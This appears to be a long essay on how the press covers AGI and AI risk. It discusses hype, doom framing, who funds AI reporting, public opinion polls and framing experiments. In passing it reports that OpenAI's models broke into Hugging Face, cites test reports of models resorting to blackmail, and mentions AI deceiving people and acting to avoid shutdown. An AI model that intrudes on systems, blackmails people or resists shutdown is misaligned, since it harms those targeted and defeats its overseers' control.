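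Hashim admitted that people had wrongly expected AGI before, but his best argument for covering it applied even if it wasn't close. AI companies were sincerely trying to build it, and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had told the Senate that it was "an entirely serious goal". Almost everyone who took the prospect seriously worked for one of those companies, so if reporters ignored the subject, a few firms would make decisions for everybody else with little scrutiny. Hashim asked for much more AI coverage, including stories about how armies and police forces might use AGI and how it would affect inequality.

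He had a professional reason to ask, as grants director at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that pays for reporting on AI, and editor of its publication, Transformer. His complaint about scoffing is also out of date. In October 2026 alone, the New York Times gave space to both Bostrom and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for forecasting rapid progress.

The comparison with climate change is weaker than it looks, because AI has no close equivalent of the scientific consensus on climate. Climate scientists agree about something that is already happening, which they can measure with thermometers and satellites and explain with well-tested physics. Superintelligence doesn't exist, so nobody can measure it. The nearest substitute for a consensus is a survey of opinion, such as the one by Katja Grace and colleagues. Its results are enough to make the danger a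 serious subject, but the estimates of the researchers surveyed varied widely.

Commercial interests also differ between climate change and AI. Oil companies spent years casting doubt on climate science, so a reporter who distrusted them would have ended up closer to the truth. Distrusting AI companies helps reporters less, because the same executives promise abundance and warn of extinction.

Hashim has a good reply, though. Climate scientists did not have today's consensus in 1988 either. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises the field for governments, published its first assessment two years after Hansen spoke. Hansen's warning deserved serious reporting before most scientists were sure he was right, and Hashim mostly wants the same for AGI.

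False balance means presenting a weakly supported view as one of two equal sides. Quoting both sides is accurate when experts are divided, so the risk of false balance depends on the claim.

| Claim in a story | How far experts agree | What would mislead readers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI, the victim and outside investigators all confirm it | Giving equal space to someone who calls it a publicity stunt |
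| Some companies are trying to build superintelligence | The companies announce it themselves | Treating the aim itself as doubtful |
| AGI will arrive within a few years | They disagree, partly about what AGI means | Quoting only laboratory staff, or only sceptics |
| AI could cause human extinction | Many think it possible, but their estimates differ greatly | Pairing someone certain of doom with someone who puts the risk at zero |

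The last case is unlike anything in climate coverage. A debate between someone whose estimate is 99% and someone whose estimate is 0% leaves out all the researchers whose estimates lie in between, even though it looks fair.

### Repeating what companies say

Hashim thought reporters were too quick to dismiss what AI companies said about AGI. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, thinks they too readily believe companies' claims about AI in general. Nielsen directed the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism when he wrote the essay and drew on published research, including studies that found coverage relied heavily on industry sources.

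The researchers who studied British coverage in 2018 concluded that it led readers to expect a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", meaning a set of technologies that together could solve almost any problem. Readers could therefore pick up an idea of AGI from stories that never used the term, such as those about hospital software and delivery robots. A Canadian team found that the country's newsrooms mostly treated AI as business news rather than science and included very few critical voices.

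Nielsen also quotes a post on X by Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. She complained that the same news organisations hype AI in every "AI summer", a period of high enthusiasm for the technology, "without even looking into their archives" to see what they printed decades earlier. Nielsen thinks she is largely right. A reporter who receives a forecast of human-level AI needs only a few minutes to look up earlier ones in the newspaper's archives.

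Past failed forecasts are a reason to doubt a new one, but they don't refute it, and they aren't evidence about what a system has already done. Nielsen acknowledges that most of the research he cites predates the boom in generative AI. Early research on British headlines about the newer systems found that they alternated between great promise and imminent danger. It would have been absurd for reporters to ignore the Hugging Face break-in just because OpenAI disclosed it. The fault Nielsen describes is taking a company's claims at face value.

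People in the technology industry have often told him the opposite. He says many computer scientists complain in private that coverage is relentlessly negative and obsessed with "killer robots". He doesn't think the research supports that complaint.

### Panic

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has studied coverage of technology for two decades, has more sympathy with that complaint. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she recalls a June 2023 cover of Time that read "THE END OF HUMANITY", with the letters A and I picked out. Fear sells, she argues, and she has some figures:

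- Microsoft's technology chief called a New York Times article about a disturbing conversation with the Bing chatbot one of the most-read stories in the paper's history.
- A Guardian journalist wrote that a piece on worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as one on best-case scenarios.
- Ian Hogarth's essay warning of "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website the day it appeared.

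These are a few hand-picked hits, but they help explain how Nielsen can find coverage mostly positive while Weiss-Blatt finds a panic. He relies on studies that count published articles, while she describes the articles people remember. If a frightening article attracts five times as many readers as a hopeful one, an outlet could publish five hopeful articles for every frightening one and people would still read both kinds equally often.

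She also complains that reporters rarely mention the two overlapping movements that she says produce most warnings of extinction. Rationalism, which grew up around the online forum LessWrong, tries to improve how people reason. Effective altruism tries to work out where charity does the most good, and some of its members concluded that reducing even a small chance of human extinction deserves a great deal of money. She names three wealthy backers: Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud. She wants every story about out-of-control AI to explain who is giving the warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for their work.

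Those are good questions, but Weiss-Blatt applies them unevenly. She wants reporters to examine the money behind the "doomsayers" while describing optimists simply as people who "build". An optimist with shares in an AI company has a financial interest too. She also writes that the "validity of the claims hardly matters" to the movements that spread them, but it matters to readers. If Tallinn paid for a piece of research, readers have a reason to check it carefully, but they can't tell from the funding whether the research is wrong.

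Other critics agree that there is a panic and blame the companies for it. Karl Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, writes that the technology industry "convinced the press to hyperventilate" that September. The French media critic Thibault Prévost (2026), in *L'IA va tous nous tuer*, thinks the coverage delighted the industry. Among that week's excesses he lists a hack by a "civilisation" of machines, an ex-employee's prophecy and some estimates of the probability of extinction. He is right to mock the word "civilisation", but the hack had already happened, unlike the events the ex-employee predicted.

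### Doom as a distraction

Natasha Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that, whatever the CEOs believe, warning about extinction is a "highly convenient" way to avoid the damage their technology already does. Her Intercept column appeared on September 14, just after Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had called for a slowdown in AI development. She finds the timing of their call suspicious because people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms.

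James O'Sullivan's essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025) explains how the distraction might work. If a coming machine could kill everyone, the people building it seem indispensable, and they can ask for vast investment, light regulation and control over the important decisions. The troubles of a warehouse worker whose handheld scanner times every movement look minor compared with extinction. O'Sullivan says the press helps by treating each small improvement in a chatbot as a step towards AGI. Investors, researchers and governments then act as if AGI were near, which gives the companies more resources to pursue it.

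He also objects to the word "alignment", arguing that it assumes superhuman AI will exist and that controlling it is a technical problem rather than a political one. Reporters don't have to accept the rest of his essay to use this objection. They can ask whose wishes a company intends its system to follow.

O'Sullivan's most concrete evidence comes from policy. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned discrimination and labour but put its strictest duties on the developers of very powerful models, and Britain built a government institute mainly to study extreme risks. But he accepts that the European Union's AI Act does try to regulate present harms, and that abstract work on superintelligence clarified questions about control, which later helped more practical research.

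Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, reply that the executives may have selfish reasons for backing a slowdown, but dismissing the danger could still be catastrophic. Lennard's own example also fits her argument poorly, because opposition to data centres was growing while executives were talking about doom. She could answer that it would have grown faster without that talk. Researchers have run experiments to test whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms.

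The two kinds of harm are less separate than either Lennard or O'Sullivan suggests. The reporter Karen Hao told Weiss-Blatt that long-term worries about AI "are actually based on real short-term worries", which will grow if nobody deals with them now. A company that releases hiring software without checking it for bias may be just as careless with a more powerful system. But a newsroom with one AI reporter still has to choose which kind of harm to investigate.

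### The beliefs behind the warnings

In *The Media Is Failing Us*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) thinks that reporters don't know enough about what their sources believe. Torres belonged for ten years to the movement behind those beliefs and calls it TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies. They include transhumanism (using technology to transform human beings), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great weight to people who might live in the far future. According to Torres, the movement's members hope that superintelligence will help create "posthuman" successors who will spread through the universe, and every major company racing to build superintelligence grew out of this movement.

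If that is right, reporters have been asking only half of an important question, because they ask whether a superintelligence will do what its makers want but seldom ask what its makers want. Torres argues that a system aligned with this ideology would probably end the human species too, by replacing it. As evidence of such hopes, Torres cites Musk's description of humanity as a "biological bootloader" for superintelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer.

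News stories generally use "existential risk" to mean human extinction. Bostrom's original 2002 definition covers anything that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or drastically and permanently limit its potential. Under that definition, an existential catastrophe could include a future in which people live comfortably but never develop further, and might not include one in which machines peacefully replace them. Torres goes further and says the term essentially means anything that would prevent a "cosmic posthuman utopia". Bostrom's wording doesn't require that reading, but a reporter who hears the term from a source should ask what it includes.

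In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan questions whether the label is informative and describes the beliefs grouped under it as only loosely connected. A researcher who worries that a model will break out of its test environment may have no wish to colonise a galaxy. Sorting people by movement can also become a way to avoid their arguments. Reporters would learn more by asking each source whether they would accept a future without human beings.

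Torres and O'Sullivan disagree about what drives the companies. Torres says that ideology came first and that profit became a significant motive only after ChatGPT. O'Sullivan says of the fight over Altman's job in November 2023, "It was never about saving humanity; it was about profit." The former AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft partly supports each view, since it kept AGI from Microsoft but later defined AGI partly by profit.

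### How reporters work

Reporters tend to give less sinister explanations, and several spoke to Weiss-Blatt for the research behind her Freethink essay. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, said that "there's no accountability in congratulating a company for achieving great AI", so reporters look for problems. Matthew Hutson of The New Yorker thought that people naturally pay more attention to threats. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica blamed a lifetime of films in which machines take over. Will Knight of Wired recalled Demis Hassabis telling him that anyone who claimed to know what AI would do was wrong, which would leave reporters with no expert who could confirm a forecast.

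Deadlines and budgets also affect coverage. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Weiss-Blatt quotes, wrote in 2024 that shallow or sensational technology stories take fewer resources to produce and often attract more readers. He thought the best work tended to appear in specialist publications with expert audiences. Hashim said that at Tarbell he and his colleagues regularly saw important stories go uncovered because newsrooms couldn't afford them.

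Reporters also depend on people inside the companies, because outsiders can't see a model before its release. CJR's *Max Read on What ‘AGI Is Coming’ Actually Means* (2025) quotes the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein, who said that "person after person" from AI laboratories and government had been telling him AGI was about to arrive. So many well-placed sources are hard to ignore, but people who work together and read the same internal results are likely to share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources.

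Confidentiality agreements make it harder for reporters to find critical insiders. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI dropped the terms. While the terms were in force, a reporter who found no former employees willing to criticise OpenAI could have wrongly concluded that none had criticisms.

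When insiders do talk, they often use jargon. Weiss-Blatt, who wants reporters to explain the movements behind AI safety, admits that this makes the task hard. For example, in a thought experiment by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, a powerful AI is given the goal "make diamonds" and kills everyone because human bodies contain useful atoms. Insiders recognise the familiar argument about badly specified goals, but a newspaper reader who sees only the conclusion may think that somebody is planning to build such an AI.

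These accounts are good evidence of the pressures reporters notice, but they can't show how often those pressures change a story. People explain their profession's faults more readily than their own, and none of the reporters Weiss-Blatt quotes admits to exaggerating. She also chose prominent journalists, most of them at well-known outlets. Someone who rewrites announcements for a small website probably has less time and fewer contacts, and may not be able to reach sources like Hassabis.

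### Who pays for AI reporting

The Tarbell Center tries to relieve some of this pressure by funding journalism about AI. Its fellowships place journalists in newsrooms for several months to write about AI, and it has supported reporting at Bloomberg, Time, The Verge and the Los Angeles Times. Max Tani reported in October that the center would also start giving grants to whole newsrooms and large reporting projects (*AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, 2026). The center aims to give out at least $10 million by the end of 2027, and the money can pay for new reporting teams (Roush, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*, 2026). The first $480,000 goes to *Machine Gods*, an NPR video podcast, with a separate $250,000 for NPR (Abu-Fadel, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, 2026). One of the podcast's two hosts is Kevin Roose,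 who wrote the New York Times article about the Bing chatbot.

Most of Tarbell's funding comes from people who worry about AI. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists about $26 million in donations since 2022. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a funder closely associated with effective altruism, gave 89%. Tallinn, also an early investor in Anthropic, gave 8%. The true shares may be slightly lower, because a database of AI safety grants can omit other donors. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* also lists several family foundations that are not among the largest funders in Manifund's list.

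Tarbell says donors have no influence over the journalism. It told Semafor that it keeps a "strict firewall" between its funding and what fellows write (*AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*). The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports Tarbell's statement that it selects fellows for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". Transformer makes a similar promise in its *Editorial standards and ethics*, and adds that "deep uncertainty" is the only correct response to the current state of AI.

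In 2025 OpenAI privately complained to NBC News that Tarbell had paid the author of an article about the company, according to *How AI coverage has been funded by AI critics* (Roush 2025). The article mentioned the Future of Life Institute, one of Tarbell's funders. Readers deserve to know that, and the Washington Examiner notes that NBC published a disclosure. But the connection doesn't show that anything in the article was wrong, and the institute's $150,000 is only about 0.6% of the donations in Manifund's list. OpenAI declined to discuss the matter with Semafor. Its complaint is some evidence against the view that talk of AI risk simply serves AI companies, though a company could enjoy hearing that its products are powerful and still dislike questions about its conduct.

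A firewall can't stop donors from influencing how much a newsroom covers each subject. Suppose a newsroom with three technology reporters receives a free fourth who specialises in AI safety. No donor reads a draft or suggests a story, yet the outlet now publishes more about AI safety than its editors would have paid for themselves. If nobody offers a free reporter to cover warehouse scanners, donors have changed the balance of the coverage. This is a fair objection from Lennard's side of the argument, and disclosure notes on individual articles don't answer it.

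Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which tested an early version of Claude Opus 4, wrote that Tarbell's fellows had read the paper before calling him and made far fewer factual errors than most reporters. He wrote this while recommending a $10,000 grant to Tarbell, so he was both a source for these reporters and one of their backers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and also supports the centre, wondered whether the field still needed such fellowships when there was so much technology reporting.

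AI companies pay for journalism as well. Richard Tofel (2026), in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, calculates that OpenAI has given US newsrooms $25 million in cash over the last few years, nearly as much as Tarbell has received from all the donors in Manifund's list. Tofel once ran the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica and has consulted for two organisations that distribute OpenAI's grants. He doesn't object to how newsrooms are using the money, and he dislikes vetting donors, because a newsroom that bans some donors will seem to endorse the rest. But he thinks journalists should be clear-eyed about a donor they also have to cover.

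Other deals tie news outlets more closely to AI companies. When The Atlantic licensed its articles to OpenAI in 2024, staff wrote a letter of concern to the magazine's leaders, as Harrison Dupré reported in *The Atlantic's Staff Is Furious About Its Deal With OpenAI*. OpenAI later bought TBPN, a daily technology talk show, reportedly for hundreds of millions of dollars. Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, told Semafor that the agreement included a commitment to editorial independence. Tarbell gives much the same assurance about its fellows, but in TBPN's case the company giving it owns the show.

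## Surveys of what the public knows and fears

Some critics say the press has caused a panic and others say it has lulled people, and polls can check some of these claims about the public. What people have heard of, what they picture and what they fear don't always match. Someone who has never heard the word "superintelligence" may still worry about a machine that nobody can switch off.

### Who has heard of AGI

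Almost everyone has heard of AI. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026, in which 48% had heard or read "a lot" about AI. That was up from 26% in 2022, but only one point higher than a year earlier. People also don't feel better informed than they did a year ago. In March 2026, 45% of adults felt they knew "a great deal" or "a good amount" about AI, compared with 47% the previous April (Quinnipiac University, 2026).

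Pollsters rarely ask about the term AGI. Morning Consult's *Most of the Public Believes Artificial Intelligence Tools Can Achieve Singularity* reports that three in five adults had seen, heard or read at least something about artificial general intelligence. Two in five knew of the "singularity", a supposed point after which machines improve themselves beyond human control. When the poll was taken, two thirds of adults had never used an AI tool, whereas about half now use chatbots. Anyone who had read about artificial intelligence could also easily have said yes to the question about "artificial general intelligence", because the term is made of ordinary words.

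In *My hobby*, the blogger nablatheta describes walking around NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, in late 2024 and asking people what the letters AGI stand for. Of the 38 people asked, 63% knew. Wrong answers included "artificial generative intelligence" and "Amazon general intelligence". Even a random sample that small could be off by 15 points in either direction, and this one wasn't random. Early attempts with strangers elsewhere suggested to nablatheta that the public's score would "round down to 0%". If some people at an AI research conference can't expand the abbreviation, a newspaper shouldn't expect its readers to, which supports the AP's rule that reporters must explain "AGI" whenever they quote it.

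### What people picture

Pew also asked people which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, either in general or by brand, and 8% named robots or science fiction such as *The Terminator*. Lichfield's guess that "AGI" makes most people think of Skynet or *Her* could still be right, because Pew's question was about AI as a whole.

There is even less evidence about how people understand the government's term "Super Intelligence". EconoTimes' *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ Push Trails ‘Artificial Intelligence’ Searches* (2026) reports a CNN analyst's finding that Google searches for the old name, "artificial intelligence", outnumbered those for the new one in all 50 states. But people search for both words they use and words they don't know, so search counts are a poor guide to understanding.

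Polls about superintelligence often define the term, so the answers show what people think of the definition rather than what they would have understood by the word. In October 2025 Clearer Thinking defined it in one line, as "AI that outperforms the ability of humans in essentially all domains". The Future of Life Institute's poll, from the same autumn, used a description of well over 100 words. According to the pollster's report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents read about "Superhuman AI" that would significantly exceed the best human performance on virtually all mental tasks. The description listed six abilities, including planning that can "outmaneuver human organizations" and designing better AI systems. It also said that Meta and OpenAI intended to build such AI, and that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months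 or even weeks.

Those additions may have affected what people thought was possible. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025, and 67% expected someone to develop superhuman AI. A few months earlier, nablatheta had paid a commercial polling service to describe superhuman AI to Americans and ask whether it would ever be possible. 25% thought so, rising to 35% when the poll was repeated later. People who have just read that large companies are building something have a reason to think it can exist. But the two polls also used different samples and questions, so the gap can't be attributed to the description alone.

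### From 30% to 95% opposed

The Future of Life Institute released its poll alongside its October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The institute's write-up, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), reports as its main result that 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or none ever. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* divided this group into 30% who said "never" and 34% who would allow development after confirmation that the technology was safe.

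In nablatheta's poll, by contrast, 75% called building superintelligent AI a bad idea and 6% called it a good one. That 75% is 45 points higher than the 30% who said "never" in answer to what looks like the same question.

The answers offered could explain most of the gap. Bryson Gillette offered a conditional answer, but nablatheta reports only "good idea" and "bad idea", with 19% choosing neither. A person who thinks "not until it's safe" could reasonably call building it a bad idea. If everyone in the institute's 34% had done so, its total would have been 64%, and the gap would have shrunk to 11 points.

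Different definitions might explain some of the remaining 11 points. The institute's description mentions "enormous benefits" as well as "extreme risks", and a reader who has just seen a list of future scientific discoveries may be more tolerant. But nablatheta also asked about AI that repeatedly improves itself, and 69% called that a bad idea, only six points fewer than for superintelligent AI. On this evidence, changing the description matters less than removing the middle answer. The company that supplies the respondents may also matter. The Sentience Institute's *AIMS Survey 2024*, part of a series on attitudes to AI and its possible sentience, found significant differences between the answers of samples from Ipsos and Prolific.

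Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, takes a larger figure from the same data. In the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, he says that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His figure appears to count everyone except the 5% of respondents who wanted development "as quickly as possible". That includes people who weren't sure, and roughly 11% who were content to let companies develop superhuman AI through normal business processes.

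News reports can make a poll even less clear. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* covered an earlier YouGov poll of 1,118 people for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation. The headline refers to preventing superintelligence from ever being achieved, but the article describes the question as one about "delaying super intelligence", which it then says means AGI. A reader can't tell whether the 63% wanted a ban or a delay, or whether it would apply to superintelligence or AGI.

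### Control, extinction, jobs and fraud

In October 2026 AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, published a survey of 2,140 US adults conducted from September 24 to 28. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% held that view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

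Those answers measure priorities rather than fears, since people can want safeguards without expecting harm. But people weren't just agreeing with every item on the list, since only about half thought promoting innovation was as important.

Other polls deal more directly with harm. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a University of Pennsylvania survey of 1,320 adults in June and July 2026 on "what type of impact" they thought AI would have over the next ten years on jobs, privacy and several other things. Anthropic (2026), which sells AI, published a much larger survey in June. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent* reports that YouGov ran it online in November and December 2025, with 51,993 people aged 16 and over.

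| Poll | What the figures measure | Loss of control or extinction | Jobs | Other harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Share expecting a negative impact | Not on the list | 58% | Privacy 69%, children's safety online 61% |
| Anthropic | Share holding each fear | Not in the top two | 64% | Dependence on AI for thinking 56% |
| nablatheta | Share worried about each risk | Losing control 57% | 56% | Deepfakes and misinformation 70%, fraud and cybercrime 66% |
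| Bryson Gillette | Share calling it a good reason not to develop advanced AI | Extinction 66%, AI that is impossible to control 66% | 61% | Concentration of power 65% |

Percentages from different rows aren't comparable, because the questions differ. Even within the last row, people judged unemployment as a reason against expert-level AI but extinction as a reason against superhuman AI. Annenberg's list covered 13 areas across two surveys, and none was loss of control, so that fear could not have ranked first however many people held it. These results therefore can't support a headline such as "Americans fear for their privacy more than their survival."

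The clearest comparison comes from nablatheta's poll, which asked about several risks together. People were about as worried about losing control of AI as about losing jobs or wages, and more worried about fraud than either. This surprised nablatheta, who had expected loss of control to seem too abstract. It's only one poll from an unnamed company, though, and in Anthropic's far larger survey, jobs were the top worry in every state.

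Fear of extinction looks much less common when the question is about extinction alone. The Future of Life Institute cites a YouGov poll from March 2025 in which 37% were concerned that AI could end the human race. In its own poll, 66% called potential extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI. The two results are compatible, since a small chance of a terrible outcome can be a good reason for caution. In the institute's poll, 23% called it a bad reason, probably because many of them didn't believe the danger was real.

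Events may have raised concern since then. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published in September 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. But "harm people" is much milder than "end the human race", so the higher figure doesn't prove that the incident raised concern.

A similar problem affects AP-NORC's finding that 64% of respondents think AI is developing too fast. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports a figure of 49% for 2023, three years earlier, but most of the 15-point difference could come from how easily respondents could say they didn't know. In the 2023 survey, 19% were uncertain, while the three answers in the AP-NORC poll add up to 99%. Leaving out the uncertain respondents raises the 2023 figure to 60%.

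Even people who share a simple fear, such as job loss, may have different technologies in mind. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who spoke to Ortutay and Sanders, imagined "a train of self-driving trucks 24/7" on the interstate. An office worker who gives the same answer may be thinking of a chatbot.

### Experts who don't know the argument

Reporters often ask AI researchers to explain such fears to the public, but expertise in building AI doesn't guarantee knowledge of AI safety. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students how familiar they were with several ideas. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on. Bostrom's argument that the grass-counting machine is dangerous depends on this idea. Someone who doesn't know it will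 struggle to explain why safety researchers worry about machines without malice.

In the abstract, Field writes that only 21% "had heard of" instrumental convergence. The detailed results a few pages later show that this 21% knew the idea well or knew "a fair amount" about it. Another 63% had either never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves 16% who knew a little. At least 37% had therefore heard of it, and probably more. A reporter who took the number from the abstract would have repeated the mistake.

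The sample was small, and only about 10% of the people Field emailed responded. Most had published at NeurIPS. No more than about ten were safety researchers, and most of those came through the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in their answers. Some people may also have read more about safety because they were already worried. Respondents hardly changed their views after reading a short passage on AI risk, which is some evidence that unfamiliarity wasn't the main reason for their scepticism.

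Some experts may also know the idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, while only 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence.

A reporter shouldn't dismiss a source for not recognising the jargon. It would be more useful to describe the grass-counting machine and ask where the reasoning fails. A sceptic who can answer is worth quoting, but replying that computers don't hate people doesn't address the argument. The safety researchers in Field's sample, in turn, knew less about some technical parts of machine learning. Someone who trains models may be the best person to explain how a system works, but a reporter asking whether it would resist being switched off needs a source who has studied that question.

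### News and worry

Bryson Gillette comes closest to linking news use with fear of AI. It sorted people by their score on 16 questions about what AI can already do. High scorers got their information about AI mainly from science communicators and traditional news, while the others relied on social media and traditional news. Among high scorers, 79% thought potential extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers.

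Traditional news was a main source for every group, so these results are weak evidence that serious journalism makes people afraid. High scorers also had higher incomes and were more likely to be over 55 and to have been to college, and any of these differences could affect their views. The quiz's correct answers include that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. People who distrust AI are more likely to get those questions right, so the quiz itself produces some of the link between knowledge and worry.

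Other polls differ on whether people who know more about AI worry more about it. In Morning Consult's poll, nearly two thirds of adults who knew of AGI or the singularity supported a pause in developing advanced AI, compared with slightly over half of the general public. But in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, the group that had heard least about AI was the most pessimistic. Among people who hadn't used AI in the past month, 53% had heard at least a moderate amount about it and 54% expected it to harm the country. Among heavy users, the figures were 91% and 29%. Using AI probably explains both differences between these groups, because people who like a tool use it more and hear more about it. People can also hear about AI from friends and advertisements, not just the news.

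People tend to see more danger for others than for themselves. In October 2025 the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults and found that 48.6% thought AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 24.1% thought it that risky for themselves. News coverage is a plausible reason, since people know their own lives directly and the rest of society partly through the media. But people also tend to assume that bad luck happens to somebody else, which could explain the gap without any influence from the news.

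Interviewing the same people twice gives better evidence, because their age and education hardly change in between. Annenberg did this with 1,241 people, first in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61% across its two full samples, and by about as much among the people it interviewed twice. But there was little change in the share who expected AI to harm the country or the share who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. News about data centres could have caused the rise in opposition, but so could higher electricity bills or construction nearby.

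## Experiments on how wording and framing change readers' views

Unlike a poll, an experiment can show whether the news itself worries people, because researchers choose at random who reads which article. If they split 800 people between two articles this way, each group will contain roughly the same share of pessimists, pensioners and heavy newspaper readers. If one group finishes clearly more worried, the articles are the likely reason. The only other explanation is luck, and statisticians can estimate how large a gap luck would produce.

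When readers respond differently to different versions of a story, researchers often call the gap a framing effect, even if, as Scheufele and Tewksbury complained, the versions differ in content as well as wording. The distinction matters for AI coverage because newsroom rules against describing AI in human terms assume that wording alone affects readers, while the complaint that doom stories distract the public is about content.

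### A name and a sentence

Software that helps decide who gets a job or a medical treatment has many names. Langer and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, proposed that using a term such as "algorithm" or "artificial intelligence" affects how people judge the software. People who know little else about a system have to rely on whatever stands out in its description, which is sometimes only the name. Researchers had used these terms inconsistently. In one series of studies on medical decisions, the descriptions ranged from "a computer program" to "a computer that is capable of artificial intelligence". If names matter, results like these are hard to compare.

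*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman and colleagues, 2021), an early framing experiment, tested whether a single sentence could change support for developing AI. Some participants read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, and others read that it could spell the end of humanity. Support was 59% among those who read the positive sentence, 55% among those who read the negative one and 58% among those who read neither. Pictures, including some of menacing AIs from films, made no difference to support, which suggests that the robot pictures in many AI news stories may not reduce it either.

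### Human-like wording

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption behind the newsroom rules on 815 people in the United States. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and excluded anyone with a background in computer science. Each participant answered questions about AI, read a packet of seven or eight pages drawn from three published articles, and then answered questions again. Four of the five packets explained either large language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products.

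The researchers wrote two versions of each explanation, adding or removing verbs used mainly for people and wording in which the software acts by itself, while keeping the facts the same. Some readers read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The fifth packet contained unedited warnings about catastrophic risks, including extracts from a New York Times article on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and from Anthropic's report on models that resorted to blackmail in tests.

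The 13 outcomes covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how much safety testing can achieve, and whether AI is good for society. The table gives the average change on three of them, each measured on a five-point scale.

| Packet | Readers | Concern about losing control | Confidence in safety testing | View of AI's effect on society |
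|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 175 | −0.29 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Language models, plain wording | 162 | −0.41 | +0.27 | +0.13 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 191 | −0.75 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 190 | −0.69 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Warnings | 97 | −0.14 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

Hou and colleagues measured how much readers' views of AI's effect on society changed after they read about language models. Readers of the human-like text and readers of the plain text both became 0.13 points more positive, so the wording made no visible difference. Comparing only final answers would have been misleading, because the group that read the human-like text finished 0.36 points more favourable than the other group but had been ahead by the same amount before reading.

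An ordinary significance test can't support a claim of "no effect". When it finds nothing, the wording may have done nothing, or the sample may have been too small to reveal what it did. Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the results:

Bayes factor for no effect = (probability of the results if wording has no effect) ÷ (probability of the results if wording has some effect)

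The second probability depends on what "some effect" means. For questions with a five-point scale, they assumed that possible effects follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of half a point. They treated a factor above 3 as moderate evidence and a factor above 10 as strong evidence.

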